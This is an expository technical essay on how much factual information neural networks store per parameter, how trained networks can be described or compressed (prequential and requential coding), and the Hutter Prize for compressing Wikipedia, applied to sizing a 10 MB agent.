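The estimates of human knowledge count bits of information, but a neural network takes up more space than the information it stores. To estimate the size of a finished agent from them, we need to know how many bits of factual information each parameter can hold. We can't measure this in models trained on web text, because nobody knows how many facts the text contains. Researchers therefore train networks on invented data and measure how much of it the networks retain.

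### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a name and six random facts: a birth date (67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), subject of study (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). These allow about 2.1 × 10^14 combinations, so storing one person's six facts takes log2(2.1 × 10^14), or 47.6 bits. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it.

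The networks learned from short English biographies that stated these facts in varied wording and order. A network's loss on the right answer, −log2(p) when counted in bits, is the part it still has to learn. A university chosen from 300 takes 8.2 bits. If the network gives the right one a probability p of one half, 1 bit is still missing, so it has stored 7.2. The storage per parameter is then

N × (log2(N₀) − name loss + 47.6 − fact loss) / P,

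where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), P is the number of parameters and the losses are the missing bits per person. The facts have to be random, since otherwise a network could infer some of them, or its designer could build them in.

Networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or wide, reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This took 1,000 exposures to each fact, in any wording. After a little further training, the networks could answer direct questions about the people, so they hadn't just memorised sentences.

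Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference. An 8-bit network can therefore use about a quarter of its file for facts.

Later measurements are similar. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, got about 1.6 bits per parameter from networks of up to 15 million parameters, although their earlier runs with other settings reached 2. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model, and found that one of them stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same biographies to test networks that run their layers repeatedly.

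### What lowers the figure

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested less favourable conditions:

| Condition | Effect on stored facts |
|---|---|
| 100 exposures instead of 1,000 | 1 bit per parameter |
| Rounding to 4 bits after training | 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Splitting the network into 32 experts | 1.3 times fewer |
| Seven parts junk text to one part useful, 100 exposures | 20 times fewer |
| The same junk, 1,000 exposures | 1.3 times fewer |
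| The same junk, 100 exposures, with a marker on useful text | 2 times fewer |

The marker works like a website's name at the top of a page. The network learns to store more from the marked text, even though nothing in its training labels which sites are reliable.

Of the three precisions, 8-bit fits the most facts into a file of a given size. Each byte holds 2 bits of fact, compared with 1 bit at 16-bit precision and 1.4 bits at 4-bit. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, so a better one might change this result. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of coarsely rounded models, still uses their figures as its baseline.

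Because of these losses, capacity is a poor guide to how many facts a particular model holds. At 2 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 could hold 2.1 trillion bits, or about 260 GB, and perhaps 200 GB after the loss from splitting it into experts. If it had learned everything under the worst conditions in the table, at 0.05 bits per parameter, it would hold less than 7 GB. The true figure could be anywhere in between, because some facts appear millions of times in web text and others only once.

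### Why another experiment found 3.6

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have memorised it, or it may have learned to multiply. They therefore compared the trained network with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. For a text x, the memorised amount is

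log2( max(p_network(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ).

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2^−100 and the trained network gives it 2^−30, the network has memorised 70 bits of the sentence. If the network does no better than the reference model, it has memorised none of the sentence.

The researchers first trained models on random data, which has no pattern to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter, though their headline estimate is 3.6. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored no additional data.

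Morris and colleagues trained one network close to the size in question, with 6.86 million parameters. It took up 13.7 MB at 16 bits per parameter and memorised 25.1 million bits, or 3.1 MB. Their capacity figure comes from networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They also trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used the largest ones to test how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data.

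Networks trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network has to share information between passages, which makes it learn general patterns. A small network trained on a lot of text may therefore use little of its capacity for particular passages.

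Allen-Zhu and Li measured the 2-bit figure before they rounded anything, although Morris and colleagues write that it came from rounding experiments. I think three other differences explain most of the gap. First, a network trained on the biographies also has to learn their English sentences, which don't count as facts. Second, a network must retrieve a biographical fact from a name and a question, while a random sequence always appears in the same order. Third, Morris and colleagues trained for much longer. A dataset just large enough to fill their 6.86-million-parameter network would have passed through it about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies.

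Nobody has varied these three conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The higher figure is the better estimate of raw storage, but the lower is more useful for sizing an agent, which has to retrieve its facts when asked.

### What fits in 10 MB

A 10 MB network with 8-bit parameters has 10 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it can hold about 20 million bits of fact. At 47.6 bits per biography, that is about 420,000 synthetic biographies. Including names lowers this to about 355,000, because recording which names are in use takes almost 9 more bits per person. Even if the network kept Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter after rounding to 8-bit precision, which they didn't test, it would hold only 36 million bits, or 4.5 MB.

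The same rate lets us convert the estimates of human knowledge into network sizes. At 2 bits of fact per 8-bit parameter, each becomes four times larger:

| Knowledge | Information | Network at 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 3 MB | 12 MB |
| Training for one profession | 4.5 MB | 18 MB |
| Landauer's estimate for an adult | 125 MB | 500 MB |

A network that stores a language and a profession would therefore take about 30 MB. It might need to be larger, because Landauer's figures come largely from recognition tests and an agent has to produce the answers itself. Ordinary compressed files store facts more densely, but the agent must spend time searching and unpacking them.

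Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB, which is 700 times the capacity of the 10 MB network. They say this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The capacity figure follows from their experiments, but the comparison is a guess. They estimate that these sources contain at most 20.5 billion words and believe that the words hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word. English text carries about one bit per character, so they are assuming that most of the text is repetition, phrasing and other material that isn't knowledge.

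*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher estimate. It calculates that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion entries of the form "SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk". That is 67 parameters per entry, so a 10 MB network could hold about 150,000 entries. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) found a similar number of parameters per fact, with one million facts in 55 million parameters and seven million in 160 million.

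At 2 bits each, 67 parameters could hold about 133 bits, far more than most single facts need. Part of the excess probably comes from limited training, because Lu and colleagues found in another dataset that memorisation kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. They also counted a fact only if the network got the whole answer right, so partly learned facts took up space without adding to the score. They extrapolated to a trillion parameters from networks of at most half a billion. I would trust the trillion-parameter estimate only to within a factor of ten.

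### Facts that follow from other facts

An agent shouldn't need to store everything it knows. If it has stored that Trump is Ivanka's father, it can work out that Ivanka is Trump's daughter. Lu and colleagues used real company records to test whether networks save space this way. They trained networks to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from its representative. The networks did about as badly as when the two sets of facts concerned different companies, so they seemed to be storing each fact twice. The same happened with facts that follow by subtraction, such as the difference between two companies' founding dates. The networks saved space only when the facts were closely related and ran in the same direction, as with a company's type and the code for that type.

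Johnston and colleagues studied why this happens, with questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A transformer processes information through its layers in one direction. By the time it has identified Bob's mother, it may already have passed the layers that store who everyone's boss is, so it needs a second copy of those facts in later layers. The amount their networks learned and the mistakes they made on new questions both fitted this explanation best, but a direct search for the intermediate answers inside the networks found nothing.

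When the networks wrote down the intermediate answer first, the results were consistent with their storing each fact only once. The written answer goes back in at the first layer, so the network can use the same stored facts again. With the 17 family and work relationships in the experiment, memorising every two-step answer would take roughly 17 times as much space as storing the single facts. A small agent therefore has a strong reason to write out its intermediate steps, though each answer then takes more computation.

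### Inferring a model's size from obscure facts

If facts need parameters, the number of facts a model knows should indicate how large it is. Bojie Li used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) to estimate model sizes that developers don't publish. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum was founded or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

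Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six landmark models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. A model's score A is its average over the seven tiers. After removing 89 faulty questions, Li fitted a line to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

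A ≈ 0.24 + 0.159 × log10(N),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and I have worked out the constant from his size estimates. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The score rises with the logarithm of size, even though capacity is proportional to size, because each tier asks about much rarer facts than the one before.

Li estimates an unknown size by solving the equation for N. He tested this method by leaving out each known model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of predictions were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as the estimate of 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion. For a new model, the 90 per cent range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. For networks split into experts, the total number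 of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters, which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts.

The line reaches zero at about 30 million parameters, so it predicts that a 10 MB network would answer none of the questions. This prediction extrapolates from models at least four times larger, which learned from general text. A 10 MB network trained only on the 1,400 answers could easily memorise them all.

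The estimates for undisclosed models are much less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed the first version, from April 2026, and found two problems. The scoring penalised wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This flattered small models, which guess more, and made the largest models look bigger than they were. About 9 per cent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has changed a great deal as a result:

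| Analysis | GPT-5.5, trillions of parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC's correction | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised version without penalties | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15 |

Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days without outside review, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision reports wide ranges, with the caveat that only two or three of the known models have a trillion parameters or more. The method also can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from caution about answering. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on one of the harder tiers the newer model declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent.

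### Whether newer models hold more

The test also shows whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Some researchers had claimed that models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of only 0.13 points a month, which could be chance. Sturb and LawrenceC found no clear improvement in the first version's data either, even after allowing for differences between companies and changing the scoring.

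This is stronger evidence than the size estimates, because it needs no extrapolation to undisclosed models. But it doesn't show that storage has stopped improving or that the models have reached their storage capacity. After a year of improvement at 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's range, a model would match one about 1.8 times its size. And developers may not train models on enough repetitions of obscure facts. Li found that models give the names of famous places and institutions much more accurately than their founding years, which fewer texts mention.

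Reasoning has improved much faster. On GPQA Diamond, an exam of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month among the 30 models for which Li had published results. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on the obscure facts by only 2.3 points on average, and not at all on the hardest tier. Newer models therefore reason better than older ones of the same size but don't clearly hold more facts.

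A small program can gain from better reasoning methods, but it still needs about half a parameter for each bit of fact that it stores in a network and can't derive. These experiments don't measure how many parameters reasoning takes. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, but only as a conceptual division, and doesn't measure the shares. A 10 MB network would have to fit all three into 10 million parameters, so it could store the full 20 million bits of fact only if it could do little else.

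## Finding the shortest description of a trained network

The size of a neural network's file limits how much the network can store but does not measure how much it has learned. The file is as large before training as after it. A billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 GB. Before training they are all random numbers, so a few lines of code and a seed can reproduce the whole file. If the network then trains on a single page of text, the code, the seed and the page are still enough to reproduce it, and together they take up a few kilobytes.

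The two ways to find a shorter description of a trained network are to compress its finished parameters and to describe the training that produced them.

### Compressing the parameters

Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least to a network's predictions. Low-rank methods replace a large table of numbers with the product of two thin ones, so a 1,000 by 1,000 table might shrink from a million numbers to 20,000. Quantisation rounds each parameter to fewer bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantisation gives the best performance per bit for language models, and that the best methods reach 4 bits per parameter or fewer with a minor loss. These methods estimate how sensitive the network's error is to each change and round where doing so raises the error least.

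Parameters can be stored in fewer than four bits, and *All for 1-Bit* (2026) describes an attempt to round those of trained language models to a single bit. But even at one bit per parameter, file size is proportional to the number of parameters, so the network trained on one page would still take up 125 MB.

Training in a random subspace partly avoids this. Start with a network's random initial parameters θ₀ and a large random matrix W, and allow only parameters of the form

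θ = θ₀ + Wφ,

where φ is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts φ alone, and a seed reproduces θ₀ and W. Chunyuan Li's team found in 2018 that 290 numbers were enough to recognise handwritten digits with 90 per cent accuracy. At 32 bits each, these take up 9,280 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes, however many parameters the full network has.

To compare such methods fairly, we also have to count what the network gets wrong. A two-part code does this by adding the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with its help. Extra detail in the model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe. For example, a detail that takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per example shortens the total only beyond 100,000 examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks behave this way,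 using digits whose colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the answer. The clues the networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the two-part code predicted. A network's shortest good description should therefore get longer as it trains on more data, even if its file stays the same size.

### Sending the data instead of the parameters

Prequential coding never sends the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training code. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, and both then train their copies on that piece. They repeat this for every later piece. By the end, the receiver has all the data and an identical trained network. The message length is

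L = log2(1/P₀(x₁)) + log2(1/P₁(x₂)) + … + log2(1/Pₙ₋₁(xₙ)),

where xₜ is the t-th piece of data and Pₜ₋₁ is the probability that the network gives it after training on the earlier ones. Each term is the network's loss in bits on data it hasn't seen yet. If we plot the loss against the amount of data, the message length is the area under the curve.

Karpathy's *microgpt* is small enough to try this on. If its loss averages 2.5 over the training run, which is a guess, each symbol takes 3.6 bits and the message for all of the about 7,000 symbols takes about 3.2 kilobytes. The trained parameters take up five times as much space.

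*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for transmitting the labels of two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten categories. The receiver already has the images.

| Code | Digits: kilobits | Digits: accuracy | Photographs: kilobits | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
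| Parameters at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned or rounded network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The figures marked "over" include only the bits that describe the network, not the bits needed to correct its mistakes. For the digits, sending a compressed network takes at least twice as many bits as sending all 60,000 labels without one. The prequential code takes 4,100 bits, or about half a kilobyte, and the receiver ends up with the most accurate network in the table. Blier and Ollivier conclude that having many parameters doesn't stop a network from compressing its data.

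A full description of the digit recogniser takes more than half a kilobyte, because the receiver also needs the training code and the 60,000 images, which take up 47 MB uncompressed. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prequential length is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity only after adding the length of the learning algorithm. Here the code would take up more space than the message, but for a large language model its size is negligible. It could matter more if both sides start with a network that somebody has already trained, because the message then leaves out everything that network had learned.

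### Paying for randomness

Prequential coding works less well for language models, because it reproduces the exact training text. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several equally good words an author chose. Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into two sums:

expected L = Σ H(xₜ) + Σ KL(P* ‖ Pₜ₋₁).

H is the entropy of the data, the part nobody could predict. P* is the true distribution of the data, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the network's predictions differ from P*. The second sum grows more slowly as the network improves, but the first keeps growing at the same rate even after the network has stopped learning.

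Assuming an average of 4 bits per token, the prequential code for a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would be 10 GB, five times the model's file size at 16 bits per parameter. The code describes both the text and the network, and the text takes up most of it.

A common remedy, which also gives the simplest estimate of epiplexity, is to subtract the number of bits that the final network needs for the same text. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data instead:

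EDL = L − n × (average loss of the final network on new examples),

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose somebody gives 60,000 images random labels from ten options. Sending the labels takes about 199 kilobits, and the trained network would need another 199 kilobits for 60,000 new random labels, so the excess description length is about zero. The network may have memorised every label, but it has learned nothing that helps with new images.

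Donoway and colleagues developed this measure to tell whether further training teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. It is less useful for finding a model's total size. It leaves out whatever the model had learned before that training, and it depends on the training method as well as the result. It also gives little weight to rare knowledge, since a rule that saves one bit on one input in a thousand improves the average by only 0.001 bits. Subtracting one length from another also doesn't produce a file that anyone could decode.

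### Requential coding

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, does describe a decodable file. It uses two networks, a student that the sender wants to transmit and a teacher that trains on real data and stays with the sender. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of the student, the same training code and the same random seed. They then repeat four steps:

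1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Because the seed is the same, the receiver can generate the same series.
2. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each candidate, and accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted candidate.
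4. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The student therefore learns from text of its own that the teacher has selected. If Q is the teacher's distribution and P is the student's, each number costs roughly

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) · log2(Q(x)/P(x)) bits.

Suppose the student picks at random from 1,024 sentences, while the teacher picks at random from only 256 of them. About one candidate in four is acceptable, so the index of the accepted candidate is usually small, and the divergence is log2(1,024/256), or 2 bits. A prequential code would take 10 bits to specify a particular sentence. The other 8 bits specify which of the 256 acceptable sentences it is, which the student doesn't need. If the student already matches the teacher, the message takes almost no bits, however varied the text is.

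Each message has a small overhead. Qiu and colleagues prove that its expected length is at most KL + 2·log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. In the example, the overhead would be larger than the saving, but it hardly matters for their language-model batches, which contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The teacher needs to be better than the student, but not so different that every batch adds a lot to the message. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave both the same design and averaged the teacher's parameters over recent steps to remove noise. From time to time, they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and trained it on real data until it performed as well as before. The new teacher usually differs less from the student. This training adds nothing to the message, because the student doesn't take part in it.

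### How far language models shrink

Qiu and colleagues first tested networks of about 100 million parameters on web text, text split into single characters, and images. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code, and its total length was less than 4 bits per parameter on all three kinds of data.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the rate was near 1 bit per parameter. Researchers call this ratio compute-optimal because it gets roughly the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. One bit is well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured as storage capacity, so these networks are far from full. Here is what the different methods would give for a billion parameters:

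| Description | Bits per parameter | Size | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| File at 16 bits | 16 | 2 GB | load it |
| Quantised file | 4 | 500 MB | load it |
| Prequential code, at 4 bits per token | 80 | 10 GB | repeat the training |
| Requential code | about 1 | about 125 MB | repeat the training |

The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew. In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, and the larger ones needed fewer bits in total. This held from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on single characters, and up to a billion on web text. A larger network learns more from each batch, so it needs fewer long messages to reach a given loss. Total bits also fell when they averaged the predictions of up to eight networks trained on one series of messages. The combined system had up to eight times as many parameters as a single network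 but needed fewer bits to reach the same loss.

Some of this advantage arises because a larger student does more computation for every bit it receives. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller networks might also compress further if a larger one helped encode their training data, but they haven't tried it.

At 1 bit per parameter, 10 MB could hold a compute-optimal model with 80 million parameters. Training it would take about a sixtieth of the compute used to train *nanochat*'s $100 model, a model Karpathy compared with a very young child. Stopping a larger network's training early might give a lower loss for the same 10 MB, but probably not low enough to make the network competent.

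Mistral Large 4 would take up about 131 GB at the same rate, an eighth of its 8-bit file but still 13,000 times the limit. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stop at a billion parameters. The true figure would be smaller if the downward trend continued, and larger if the model was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### What it takes to pack and unpack the file

To recover the network, the receiver has to generate every accepted batch and train the student on all of them. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computing as ordinary training. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 2.6 times as many as in the *nanochat* run, so it would cost a few hundred dollars. The sender and receiver must also get exactly the same result from every calculation, since a small difference would make their students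 generate different candidates.

The network takes up its full 2 GB again after unpacking. This makes the 125 MB file more like an installer than a ready-to-run program. Runtime memory doesn't count towards size, so we can still treat the file as a finished agent if we allow a long installation before it starts work. An agent that has to be ready immediately needs the quantised file.

Packing the file is much harder, because the sender may have to try about 2^KL candidates for each batch. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the KL divergence averages 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens. No computer could generate 2^26,000 candidates, so Qiu and colleagues didn't produce any compressed files. They sampled the training text directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student, and calculated how long the messages would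 have been.

Smaller blocks would make packing possible, but the file would be longer. If the divergence were spread evenly, a block of 200 tokens would carry 10 bits and need about 1,000 candidates. Overhead would add as many as 12 bits to each block, so the billion-parameter model would take about 280 MB, which is still less than 500 MB. Packing it would use roughly 700 times as much computing as training, which is a lot but not absurd.

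Requential coding also reproduces only the student. To compress an existing model this way, somebody would have to train a student to imitate it, and the copy would differ slightly from the original.

### Short descriptions and performance on new data

If a network with a short description fits a lot of data, it probably hasn't done so by luck, because there are few short descriptions to choose from. A standard theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

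error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where L is the network's description length in bits and n is the number of independent training examples. The 9,280-bit digit recogniser trained on 60,000 images, so with 99 per cent confidence its error on new images is at most 23 percentage points higher than on those images. With the 8.6 million bits of an ordinary 32-bit network, the formula allows an error above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

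Similar guarantees exist for language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives one from quantised models and finds that quantisation does less damage to larger models. Requential codes give stronger guarantees than quantisation, even a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses nothing. For models trained on 2 billion characters, the guaranteed loss on new text fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A guarantee based on the number of parameters would have become weaker as the models grew.

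Repeating the data has the opposite effect. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model many times on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew faster. The guarantee was best after about one pass, because the model then increasingly memorised particular passages.

A guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't show that description length predicts which networks do well. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026). They trained 540 image-recognition networks with different depths and settings, and calculated each one's prequential regret, which is the prequential length minus the final network's loss on its own training data. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The best competing measure reached 0.84, and a direct estimate of the information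 in the parameters reached 0.25. The regret's correlation was also above 0.9 for 99 networks on a harder set of photographs.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as one kind of description length for the trained parameters. This gives the subtraction a theoretical basis, but only if, roughly, the network fits its training labels almost perfectly without simply memorising them. Three of the 99 networks had learned so little that their regret was negative, and a description length can't be negative. A language model that sees most of its text once doesn't come close to a perfect fit. Yang and colleagues didn't test language models, so their result supports the link between compression and learning in general but doesn't confirm the figure of 1 bit per parameter.

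### Why a failure to compress proves nothing

Every length in this section is only an upper bound on the shortest possible length. AlphaZero's weights, for instance, have a very short description, but quantising them would not reveal it.

Requential coding also wastes space on information that the network learns early in training and later forgets. The messages used to teach it stay in the file, and nobody knows how to remove the forgotten information. The code can therefore only get longer as training continues, even if the network ends up simpler.

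When quantisation stops working at 2 or 3 bits per parameter, rounding has reached its limit, but the network may contain less information than that. Better methods of description reduced the size from 16 bits per parameter to 4 and then to about 1, and there is no reason to think that 1 is the minimum. However, nothing suggests that a language model of this kind could shrink by another factor of thousands.

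### Finding a small network and storing one

Large networks often compress well after training. One reason people don't train small ones from the start is that large ones are easier to train. A large network has more ways to reduce its error, and it learns more from the same data. Once it is trained, many of its parameters turn out to be unnecessary. Compression by a factor of ten is common, and a factor of a hundred is sometimes possible if some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

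Distillation trains a small network on the large network's answers, which can be easier to learn from than the original data. The small network may then perform better than it would have with ordinary training. This would show that it was already large enough for that performance and that ordinary training had failed to find the right parameters.

Training in a random subspace is a partial exception, because it searches for only 290 numbers from the start. But every calculation still runs through the full network, so this shortens the description without saving much computing or memory. Requential coding has a similar limitation, because the shortest codes for a given loss come from the largest students, and the receiver has to build the whole student to use them.

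Nobody has proved that finding a small network requires training a large one first, and better training methods might find small ones directly. For now, if a 10-million-parameter network fails to learn something in ordinary training, that is weak evidence that no 10 MB network could do it. A builder could also use a terabyte model to find a 10 MB agent, since only the agent's own size counts.

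## Compressing an encyclopaedia

Qiu and colleagues calculated how long their codes would be without producing any files, but people who compete at compressing text have to produce them. For about twenty years, these competitors have been looking for the shortest program that prints one particular gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the best so far take up a little under 110 MB. An encyclopaedia contains a lot of human knowledge, so this looks like a direct way to measure how much space knowledge needs.

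### Turning predictions into a file

Any program that predicts text can also compress it, usually by arithmetic coding, which turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2024) illustrates the method with the message AIXI, written in an alphabet of three symbols, A, I and X.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the three symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the message:

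| Next symbol | Predicted probability | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| X | 0.35 | 0.2655 to 0.36 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.3222 to 0.3411 |

Any number in the last interval identifies the message. The encoder writes binary digits until every number that begins with them lies inside the interval. Here that takes seven digits, 0101010, which cover the numbers from about 0.328 to 0.336. The decoder runs the same predictor. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first symbol must be A. The decoder then makes the same second prediction as the encoder and works out the other symbols one by one.

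The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities, 0.0189, and −log2(0.0189) is 5.7 bits. Rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits to a message of any length. A compressed file is therefore almost exactly as long as the predictor's total loss in bits, so better prediction means better compression. The usual measure is bits per byte, the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes.

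The compressed file can't be read without the decoder, so a fair measure of size includes both. Otherwise somebody could put the whole encyclopaedia in the decoder and shrink the file to a single bit, as with the invented language in which "1" stands for Mistral Large 4.

### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has run a prize for compressing Wikipedia since 2006. The test file was originally 100 MB. Since 2020 it has been enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006 (Mahoney, 2006, *About the Test Data*).

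Entrants to the Hutter Prize submit a compressor and a self-extracting archive, a program that reproduces the file exactly. The score is the combined size of the two. Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine, with no graphics processor and no outside data. Entrants may tune their programs to this one file, even if the programs then fail on every other. A new record must be at least 1 per cent smaller than the last, and it earns a share of 500,000 euros equal to the percentage reduction.

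Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024 and received 7,950 euros. By then, four winning entries had reduced the 2019 baseline by a total of 5 per cent. The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed no later winner in June 2026. The next winner will need a total below 109,685,197 bytes. The status of *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, is unclear because its page gives neither a total size nor a committee decision.

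### How the record program works

The record program, *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024), predicts the text one bit at a time by combining 461 models. Each model bases its prediction on something different, such as the last few letters, the last few words or what followed the same letters earlier. Small neural networks called mixers learn which models to rely on in each situation. One of the models is an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences. The program starts with very little knowledge and learns from the text it has already decoded.

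Orav and Knoll also built some knowledge of English and Wikipedia into the program. It has a dictionary of 44,515 words. It reduces words to their stems, so it can treat "walked" and "walking" as related, and it ignores conjunctions and articles in some of its predictions. It also recognises Wikipedia's templates, links and tags.

Before compression, the program puts articles on similar subjects next to each other, so that what it learns from one can help it compress the next. To find a good order, Orav and Knoll used a separate language model to represent each article as 1,024 numbers, reduced these to a single number and sorted the articles by that number. They then moved some types of page to the end by hand.

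The self-extracting archive is 110,351,665 bytes, of which 110,111,245 are compressed text. The remaining 240 KB or so is the decompressor, including roughly 100 KB that appears to be the dictionary. By the definitions used for sizing programs, the decompressor is a learning program and the compressed text is its training data. Even with its libraries included, the decompressor is smaller than *nanochat*, but it needs 65 hours and nearly 10 GB of memory to reproduce the encyclopaedia.

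The time limit also affects the design. Making the code of *cmix-obias* 76 per cent faster left time for a larger LSTM. The program also includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained parameters, which are worthwhile only if they save more space than they take up.

### Results without the limits

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in March 2026, accepts programs that exceed the prize's limits on time and memory. Its scores include the size of the decompressor but not the compressor.

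| Program | Total size | Bits per byte | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB | 2.58 | 17 seconds |
| xz | 197.4 MB | 1.58 | 20 seconds |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 MB | 0.88 | about 3 days |
| cmix v21 | 108.2 MB | 0.87 | 7 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 107.3 MB | 0.86 | 3 days |

The first two are everyday compressors. *fx2-cmix* is derived from *cmix*, a larger program that uses 31 GB of memory. The best result, from *nncp*, is only 3 per cent smaller than that of *fx2-cmix*.

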